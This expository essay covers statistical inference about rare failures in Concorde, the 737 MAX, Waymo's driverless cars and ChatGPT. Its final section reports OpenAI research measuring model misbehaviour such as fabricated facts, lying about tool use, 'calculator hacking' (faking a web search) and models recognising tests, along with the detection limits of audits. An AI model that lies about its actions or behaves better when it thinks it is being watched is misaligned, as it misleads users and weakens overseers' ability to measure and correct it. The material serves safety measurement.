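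Concorde's one crash in 80,000 flights gives an estimate of 12.5 crashes per million flights, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 70. This interval assumes that the number of flights was fixed in advance, but people calculated the rate because Concorde had just crashed. If the record is treated instead as a wait for the first crash, the upper end falls to 46 and the lower end stays the same. Either way, the crash did not show that Concorde was the most dangerous airliner. Even with a true rate of one fatal accident per million flights, it would have had an 8% chance of at least one in 80,000. In a ranking of many aircraft types, a single accident can easily give a rarely flown type the worst rate. AirSafe Journal gave Concorde the highest rate in its list but questioned whether the comparison was fair.

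Concorde's safety record can be compared with the certification standard in flight hours. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC*, the aircraft that crashed had flown 11,989 hours in 4,873 flights, an average of about 2.5 hours per flight. If that was typical of the fleet, Concordes had flown about 197,000 hours before the crash. With no fatal accidents in that time, the fatal accident rate could be put below about 15 per million hours. Regulators had aimed for one per 10 million hours from system failures, so after 24 years of service the upper limit was still about 150 times the target.

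An assessor who trusted the designers' analysis could have reached a much lower limit than one in 27,000 from the same flights. Suppose the assessor had been 99% sure from the start that Concorde's chance of crashing was negligible. After 80,000 flights without a crash, the method of Bishop and colleagues would put the chance of a crash on the next flight below about one in 20 million. With 90% initial confidence, the limit would be about one in 2 million.

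The *Concorde Accident Report* by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, lists 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, or about one for every 1,400 flights. Twelve damaged the wings or fuel tanks, including six in which a tank was punctured. None caused a fire. BEA left out another 21 cases because each rested on a single source without details.

The worst of the early cases occurred at Washington in 1979, when debris from a tyre and wheel punctured three tanks and fuel leaked at 4 kg a second. The French manufacturer, Aérospatiale, concluded that burst tyres were more likely and more dangerous than the certification had assumed. Operators fitted stronger wheels and tyres and a system to detect low tyre pressure. But Aérospatiale judged the risk of fire to be limited, partly because the holes and the leak had been small. After further tests in 1980, engineers decided that the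 underside of the wing needed no extra protection.

The tyre record could not have shown whether that was right. There were no fires in 57 tyre failures, which put the chance of a fire below about 5% per failure. Multiplying that limit by the rate of tyre failures gives an upper limit of about 37 fires per million flights, almost the same as the limit from counting flights. Six punctures without a fire showed only that the chance of a fire after a puncture was below 39%.

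The crash also involved a kind of damage that had not occurred in any of the earlier cases. A tyre ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another airliner, and a piece of the tyre weighing about 4.5 kg struck the underside of the wing. BEA's most likely explanation is that the impact pushed the fuel inside a full tank against a nearby part of the tank wall, which burst outwards. About 60 kg of fuel a second poured out and caught fire. Investigators later fired pieces of tyre at test tanks but could not reproduce the rupture, because their equipment could not match the conditions. Engineers testing before the crash, without knowing what to look for, would have been very unlikely to find it.

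The burst tyre led to a fuel leak, a fire and a loss of thrust on two engines, so multiplying the separate probabilities of these failures would have given a far too low estimate. In its *Concorde Recommendations*, BEA called the destruction of a tyre "not an improbable event on Concorde". The rarity of the disaster depended on how often a destroyed tyre would lead to the other failures, which nobody had been able to measure.

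### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a much smaller step from existing aircraft. The FAA approved the MAX 8 in March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate, and Flying describes the plane as the 12th derivative of the original 737. Its first commercial flight was that May. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal.

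Both crashes involved new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was a refurbished part with an error of 21 degrees, so MCAS pushed the nose down even though it was not too high.

The number of flights has to be estimated from deliveries. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* counts 387 aircraft in service by March 2019, nearly 150 of which Boeing had delivered in the five months between the crashes. If deliveries were steady before the first crash, the fleet had accumulated about 170 aircraft-years by then and 285 by the second crash. The table assumes that each aircraft made five flights a day. Doubling that number would halve the MAX's rates.

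| Record | Flights | Fatal crashes | Crashes per million flights | 95% upper bound or interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, just before its crash | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | below 37.5 |
| Concorde, including its crash | 80,000 | 1 | 12.5 | 0.3 to 70 |
| 737 MAX, just before the Lion Air crash | about 315,000 | 0 | 0 | below 9.5 |
| 737 MAX, including the Lion Air crash | about 315,000 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.08 to 18 |
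| 737 MAX, including both crashes | about 520,000 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.5 to 14 |

The interval still included the world fleet's rate after the first crash, but not after the second. At the 2012–2016 world rate of one fatal accident in 3.5 million flights, two or more crashes in 520,000 flights would happen by chance about 1% of the time. That is strong evidence, but weaker than it looks, because people singled out the MAX after the crashes and some aircraft type has to have the worst record. The shared cause of the two crashes is much stronger evidence of a design fault.

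Boeing's analysis had relied on the pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS. FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise and react to this kind of fault within four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, long enough to have lost a real aircraft. The House Transportation Committee found the result mentioned in at least six internal Boeing documents, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

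Boeing didn't use a simulator to examine the loss of one sensor followed by false data from the other, because it had calculated that this combination was extremely improbable. It also didn't repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after it changed the design of MCAS during flight testing.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle the fault. On 3 December it completed an estimate that, if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people. The estimate assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and a life of 30 years, and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly.

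Fifteen crashes in 30 years is one every two years. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for all 30 years, that is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If each aircraft made five two-hour flights a day, one failure condition would cause almost 30 crashes per billion flight hours, nearly 30 times the certification limit.

Over a few months, however, the same rate amounts to a small risk. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If deliveries continued at the same pace, the estimate implied about a 3% chance of another crash before then. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and the second crash came 14 weeks after the estimate.

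The FAA's figures implied only about a 1% chance of a crash between its order to the airlines and 10 March. The estimate was probably too low, though the crash could have been very bad luck. An obvious possible reason is the assumption about pilots. If one in ten pilots had failed to respond properly, the same calculation would have given about 150 crashes over the fleet's life and roughly a 10% chance of one in those four months.

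### What a safe fleet reveals about a new type

The fleet's good record is evidence about whatever the new type shares with it. The failure rates of shared parts carry over to the new type, and decades of safe new types are a reason to trust the methods that engineers and regulators use. An assessor's initial confidence of 90% or 99% has to come from this evidence. Littlewood and Strigini also considered how much a maker's earlier successes support confidence in its next product.

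The fleet's record is much weaker evidence about new features. Earlier 737s did not have MCAS, so exposure to an MCAS failure began with the MAX's first flight.

A dangerous new aircraft type can also enter service without visibly changing the fleet's accident rate. If 1% of the world's flights used a type 20 times as dangerous as the rest, the overall rate would rise by only 19%. One year's figures are too uncertain to show a rise that small.

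Even the new type's own crashes can take a long time to outweigh a good prior reputation. Suppose an assessor was 99% sure that the MAX would have 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights and gave a 1% chance to a rate of 4 per million. Based only on the number of crashes and the estimated number of flights, the chance that the MAX had the higher rate would rise to about 6% after Lion Air and 36% after Ethiopian Airlines. The investigation was far more informative than the crash count. Soon after the first crash, the FAA knew that one faulty sensor had made MCAS push the aircraft's nose down, and every other MAX had the same software.

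## Driverless cars: a learned system with hundreds of millions of miles

The safety target for a driverless car is much easier to test than the one for a new airliner. About one person dies on American roads for every 92 million miles driven, which at 25 miles an hour is one death in 3.7 million hours. The limit for each catastrophic failure condition of an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours. But engineers have less evidence of a driverless car's safety before its first trip. Much of the driving software comes from machine learning, which fits a program to examples, and the established methods for checking conventional code don't work well on it. Developers therefore depend heavily on the driving record.

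Exposure is usually measured in miles driven. It matters a great deal where those miles were driven, because a mile on an empty suburban street differs from a mile in city traffic much more than one airline flight differs from another.

### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. They started from the US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance without a death that would show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier is

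3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

Estimating the death rate takes much longer. When the count is x deaths, the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate on either side. To get within 20%, the cars would have to be involved in

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

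At the human rate, that takes 96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 400 years.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distances shrink by the same factor. The table applies both formulas to the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to match the human rate | Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% |
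|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The distance needed to show that driverless cars are better than human drivers depends on how much better they are. If they really had 20% fewer deaths, it would take about 5 billion miles before the upper limit on their death rate could be expected to fall below the human rate.

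Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe in this way before releasing them. By 2015, Google's test fleet had covered only 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven about 200 times as far without a human driver, nearly all of it after opening its taxi service to the public.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its own crash data come from reports that federal regulators require, and the data on human drivers come from police records. It counts every crash in which something hit its car, whoever was at fault.

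Waymo's crash rate is the number of its own cars that crash per mile, so the rate for human drivers it is compared with must also count vehicles. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

Waymo also adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It adjusts the human rate for injuries again because about 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. The table shows the results, with 95% intervals calculated from the crash counts.

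| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. The human rates rest on billions of miles, so chance hardly affects them, but the adjustments made to them could be wrong. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

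Driverless cars also have fewer injuries partly because they often travel empty, which has nothing to do with how well they drive. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found similar results by another method. It covered Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

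Both studies compare Waymo with the average of all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

### Deaths

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but its cars have been involved in fatal collisions. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first one involving a driverless Waymo to January 2025. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park and was thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. A third death happened after the period the data covers, and in a city it doesn't include. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck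 a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

At the national human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If there were two, Waymo's rate was 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The human rate is well inside that interval. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths over that distance 43% of the time.

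A local benchmark is less favourable to human drivers. In the places that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is twice the national rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. This is some evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly, but one overlooked death would weaken it considerably.

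Deaths may have fallen less than serious injuries, although both counts are tiny. If deaths had also fallen by 95% from the local human rate, we would expect only about 0.3 fatal crashes, and two or more would happen about 4% of the time. A crash in which someone else hits a Waymo at high speed can be fatal however carefully the Waymo is driving.

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, because it considers the distance too short to detect a difference. With two deaths on record, its cars would need to drive about 580 million miles, rather than the 275 million needed with none, to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below the national human rate. At the pace of early 2026, they would reach that distance around the end of 2027, but each further death would increase the distance needed. If their true death rate were 80% below the human rate, they would have an 87%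 chance of driving 580 million miles with no more than two deaths.

### What pooling the miles assumes

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software and hardware. An average from those totals is a good guide to the next mile only if the miles are exchangeable, so that an old mile in Phoenix can stand in for a new one in Atlanta.

The injury record gives some support for this. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with 544 fewer injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 82%. Subtracting those figures from the later totals leaves about 64 injury crashes in the most recent 100 million miles, against about 361 expected. That is also an 82% reduction, so the company expanded quickly without an obvious loss of safety.

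Waymo's injury crash rate is also fairly consistent across cities. It ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and chance alone would produce differences that wide about one time in five. Human drivers' rates vary more than threefold, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

But a large total can hide a bad software release. Suppose a release drives 5 million miles before it is replaced. The whole fleet drove that far in about nine days in early 2026. At the average rate, the release would have three or four injury crashes. One twice as dangerous would have about seven, but an ordinary release would have seven or more about 6% of the time. The company might replace the software before the crash count clearly showed the problem.

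The software's mistakes are even harder to see in the total, because other drivers cause most crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. If the software contributed to a tenth of all injury crashes, a doubling of its mistakes would raise the total by only 10%. Over 100 million miles, that would mean about 74 crashes instead of 67, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

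Cars that share software can also fail together. In April 2026 the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, leaving cars stopped across the city, some on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. A thousand cars that each drive a thousand miles provide a million miles of evidence about ordinary collisions, but far less evidence about a fault that stops all of them at once.

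New places and vehicles weaken the assumption further. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun testing its sixth-generation system on a new Hyundai model with a specialist on board. Denver gets a lot of snow, unlike any of the five cities in Waymo's safety data. The data also contain little evidence from Atlanta, the newest of the five. Waymo's figures show no serious crashes there, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, and none about 15% of the time.

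### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other cities.

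Waymo's safety record on city streets could not have ruled out its cars entering freeway closures. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is still good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets.

Crash counts would also have missed the problem on the freeways themselves unless a car hit something. Driving into a work zone is a precursor to a crash, like an airliner landing too fast. The three cars on Route 101 met the same closure with much the same software, so their failures were not independent and may amount to little more than one.

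The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken corrective steps. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November order was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year. Evidence that a fix works has to come from work zones the cars encounter afterward, and they drive many miles for each one.

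How a company defines a crash can also keep a freeway failure out of its record. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet qualified for freeways onto Route 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count in the company's comparison even if it had happened on an ordinary street. Police records also leave out untouched vehicles, so the rule treats Waymos and human drivers alike, but it misses harm of this kind.

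### Bootstrapping confidence

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and its cars drove only 74,000 miles that year. Even if no one had died, that would have been only enough driving to conclude that their death rate was below about 3,700 times the human rate. Any company that introduces a new kind of car starts with similarly little evidence, and most begin with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong.

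Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) set out rules for how fast such a fleet can grow in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They estimate how likely the cars are to get through the next stage without a mishap, which requires much less evidence than showing that their accident rate is very low. As with inference from failure-free flight hours, the estimate depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

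Let P be the assessor's initial confidence that the cars have no fault that would cause a mishap. They then drive some distance safely, and the company wants them to drive k times that distance next. If they do have a fault, let x be the chance that they would have got through the first stage anyway. The chance of no mishap in the next stage is then

[P + (1 − P) × xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that makes the result lowest. Very dangerous cars would probably have had a mishap already, and nearly safe ones are unlikely to have one soon, so the worst case is in between. With P at 90% and k at 5, the worst case is an x of about 0.69, and the chance of no mishap is still 94%.

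Initial confidence largely determines how fast the fleet can expand. For 95% confidence in the next stage, an assessor who starts at 92% can let the fleet drive five times the distance it has already driven. One who starts at 82% can allow only the same distance again, and one who starts at 50% can allow a fifth of it.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80% confident, from simulations and track tests, that a car will have no more than one accident per 100 million km on public roads. The assessor wants 90% confidence that each stage will pass without an accident, which allows three times the past distance. Each car drives 10,000 km a month.

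| Stage | Cars | Car-months driven safely by the end | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Month 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Month 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After three months, the nine cars could run for another 4.3 months. The calculation treats an accident rate of one per 100 million km as zero, which is reasonable for roughly the first 100 car-months.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance quickly. In another example, five vehicles on a restricted site such as a factory run safely for two years, or 120 vehicle-months. With k at 5, they can run for another 600 vehicle-months, which would take the same five vehicles ten years. If a production line adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts only about ten months. Further safe driving extends the allowance, and starting the line more slowly keeps it from dropping so sharply.

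The method assumes that neither the cars nor their surroundings change. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold only for short periods between software updates, unless the company can show that each update is at least as safe as the last. The same problem arises when evidence about one AI model is used to assess the next.

A single mishap also removes all the confidence the 2022 method has built up. After many mishaps, ordinary statistics can estimate the rate, as they already do for Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo has had too few fatal crashes to estimate their rate precisely, and the 2022 method does not cover them either, because it requires a record with no mishaps.

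### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues that bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he criticises arguments based only on miles without a mishap. He also criticises arguments that a system is "probably perfect", which is close to the assumption Bishop and colleagues start from. He sees the same problem in releasing software updates in phases.

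Arithmetic supports the first part of the objection. A car with 100 times the human death rate would still have a 90% chance of driving 100,000 miles without a death. If the company took that clean record as permission to drive another million miles, the chance of killing someone would be about two in three. The people at risk would include pedestrians who never agreed to be part of a test. In 2018 one of Uber's development cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and Uber's programme shut down.

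Test cars can carry a human driver who takes over when something goes wrong, and engineers can later work out what the software would have done. This lowers the risk, but human supervisors are not fully reliable. In January 2026 a safety driver for another company, May Mobility, fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel. His hand prevented the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

Bishop and colleagues could make the stronger reply that their method requires confidence from other evidence before the first public trip, so safe miles alone are not enough. The method also gives the risk of each stage in advance, so a regulator can refuse a stage or slow the expansion.

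But the risk in Bishop and colleagues' own example is high. The chance of an accident in the last stage, which covers 390,000 km, could be up to 10%. It would be about 0.4% at one accident per 100 million km, which they describe as close to the average for human drivers. The true risk could be far lower than 10%, but a regulator could reasonably refuse to expose the public to that worst case. Reducing the worst case to 1% at the same rate of expansion would require 98% initial confidence instead of 80%.

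Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on test mileage. A safety case is the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. The two approaches become more alike as the permitted risk falls. If a regulator requires 99% confidence at each stage, almost all of that confidence has to come from the safety case before the cars reach public roads.

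## ChatGPT conversations: misbehaviour rates OpenAI can count

Driverless taxis need years to cover enough miles to measure their rarest failures, but ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has no such shortage of exposure. It had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The latest figure for messages is more than 3 billion a day in August 2025, from Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). If users still send as many messages each, the total is now about 5 billion a day.

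Even if ChatGPT receives only 3 billion messages a day, that is about 78 times the number of airline flights in all of 2025.

In ChatGPT conversations, the natural trial is one reply to one message, and a failure is a reply that shows a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as inventing a search result. OpenAI can count these failures in a way outsiders cannot because it holds the conversations, but it examines only a tiny share of them.

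### Messages served and messages examined

Unlike airliner crashes, most bad chatbot replies attract no attention. A user who receives an invented fact may believe it, and a user who wanted harmful instructions has no reason to report getting them. OpenAI can count these failures only if a person or an automated grader examines the reply.

The number of replies examined therefore sets the detection floor, which is the lowest failure rate that a sample and a method of checking can reliably reveal. Suppose that one reply in 10 million contains a certain failure. At 3 billion replies a day, it happens 300 times a day. If OpenAI examines a million replies chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is

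1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^(1,000,000) ≈ 9.5%

The chance of catching a case would be the same if ChatGPT served a thousand times as many users. OpenAI would have to examine about 30 million replies for a 95% chance of catching at least one case, and about 340 million to measure the rate to within 40%.

OpenAI's largest published sample of this kind has about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. At its 2025 volume, ChatGPT would handle about 42 billion messages in two weeks, or 60,000 for each conversation in the sample. If none of the 700,000 replies contained a given failure, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 230,000. Using all 42 billion messages as the sample size would make that limit 60,000 times too low.

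### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Before releasing a new model, developers have no real user conversations with it to examine. They usually test it on prompts they have written or selected to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can show what the model might do under pressure, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a different method that they developed at OpenAI. It has five steps:

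1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the grading instructions for each kind. An AI grader then labels the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast.
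5. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

For example, a user may have asked the old model to check a claim against a website. The new model gets the same request and says it read the site, although it never opened it. The grader would count this as lying about tools, even if the old model had answered honestly.

The method also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

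The study used about 1.3 million real conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the other 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence, because the researchers fixed them before seeing the results. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

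### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows seven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
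| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across all three forecast models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of 20 when the true rate is 10 is as wrong as a forecast of 200 when the true rate is 100. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

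A high correlation is easy to achieve with these data because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's predictions and the actual rates. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change gives 0.87, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 with either method.

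In the researchers' planned test, the simulation also did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score, which depends heavily on the most common kinds, was slightly worse. Its forecast for fabricated facts was less than half the true rate, and with that kind excluded, its average score would have been slightly better.

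The simulation is more useful when a rate changes a lot. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted eight more accurately than the previous rate did. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor in all 11 cases. Developers also don't know in advance which rates will change.

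Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with hard prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these in launch decisions. For large changes in harmful content, the simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

With only 13 cases, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and from 25% to 81% for the hard prompts. But both methods were applied to the same 13 changes, and the simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was. If the methods were equally good, one of them would be right in all five about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremism. The hard prompts drew no extremist replies from any of the models, so they could not show which model was worse.

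### The error on calculator hacking

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, although the simulation had predicted a sharp fall.

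Random variation in the real sample cannot explain the gap. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would mean roughly 250 cases in 700,000 replies, enough to measure the rate to within about 13%.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. To measure the error from the simulation itself, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, so that the prompts were the same, and compared the new replies with the real ones. If the simulation had reproduced the live system perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers had generated the replies with different software from the live service's, and they say they have since fixed this problem.

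Simulating ten times as many conversations would have made the estimated rate more precise without correcting this error.

### New kinds of misbehaviour

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about one in 35,000 replies (0.003%) or more. They derived this threshold from the sample size and the limits of their audit.

They assumed that the audit would recognise any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 replies. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was above the threshold. That leaves an error allowance of 0.5% for each kind. The threshold is therefore the rate θ at which

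P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 replies) = 0.005

Under the Poisson model, this happens when the expected number of cases is 20. So

θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁵

This is almost seven times the limit of one in 230,000 that the rule of three gives for the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten cases instead of one, which raises the expected count from 3 to 15.7. Allowing for ten kinds of misbehaviour raises it to 20.

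The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. How reassuring this is depends on whether ten cases are enough for the audit to detect a pattern. Its only real test so far was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated conversations would have found that behaviour before the release, but it was a fairly easy case because it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. If the audit needed 50 cases to detect a pattern, its detection threshold would rise to about one in 10,000.

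A misbehaviour just below the stated threshold could still happen often. If its rate were the same across all of ChatGPT's traffic, it would occur about 86,000 times in 3 billion replies a day.

### Differences between users and tasks

An average rate can hide a high risk for some users. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. Suppose one message in 500 comes from someone at risk of self-harm, and all the unsafe replies go to those messages. The rate for those messages would be almost 2%.

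The sample is also limited to the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before they answer, and to users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, programs that connect directly to the models, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. They also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the main study.

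These exclusions could matter a lot for deliberate misuse, because someone planning a crime might well avoid a setting that lets OpenAI study the conversation. If half of all traffic were excluded and had ten times the measured rate, the overall rate would be 5.5 times the measured one.

The mix of uses also changes over time. Six months after joining, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, analysing and finding images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after an image model came out in April 2026. By November, people were making 1.5 billion images a week, and 250 million people a week were using voice features, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report of an interview with an OpenAI executive.

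Misbehaviour rates varied even while the same model was in service. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, though the largest variations were between models. Some of the weekly variation may be chance. A misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times on average in a week's sample of 50,000 replies, so three cases one week and eight the next would not be surprising. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods.

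ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates seem less stable than airline accident rates, so one month's rate predicts the next month's less reliably. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which should resemble the next deployment more closely than older ones do.

### Agents that use tools

In ordinary chat, regenerating one reply is a reasonable approximation. When the researchers simulated several turns of conversation, their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. An agent such as Codex is harder to simulate because it may use tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next.

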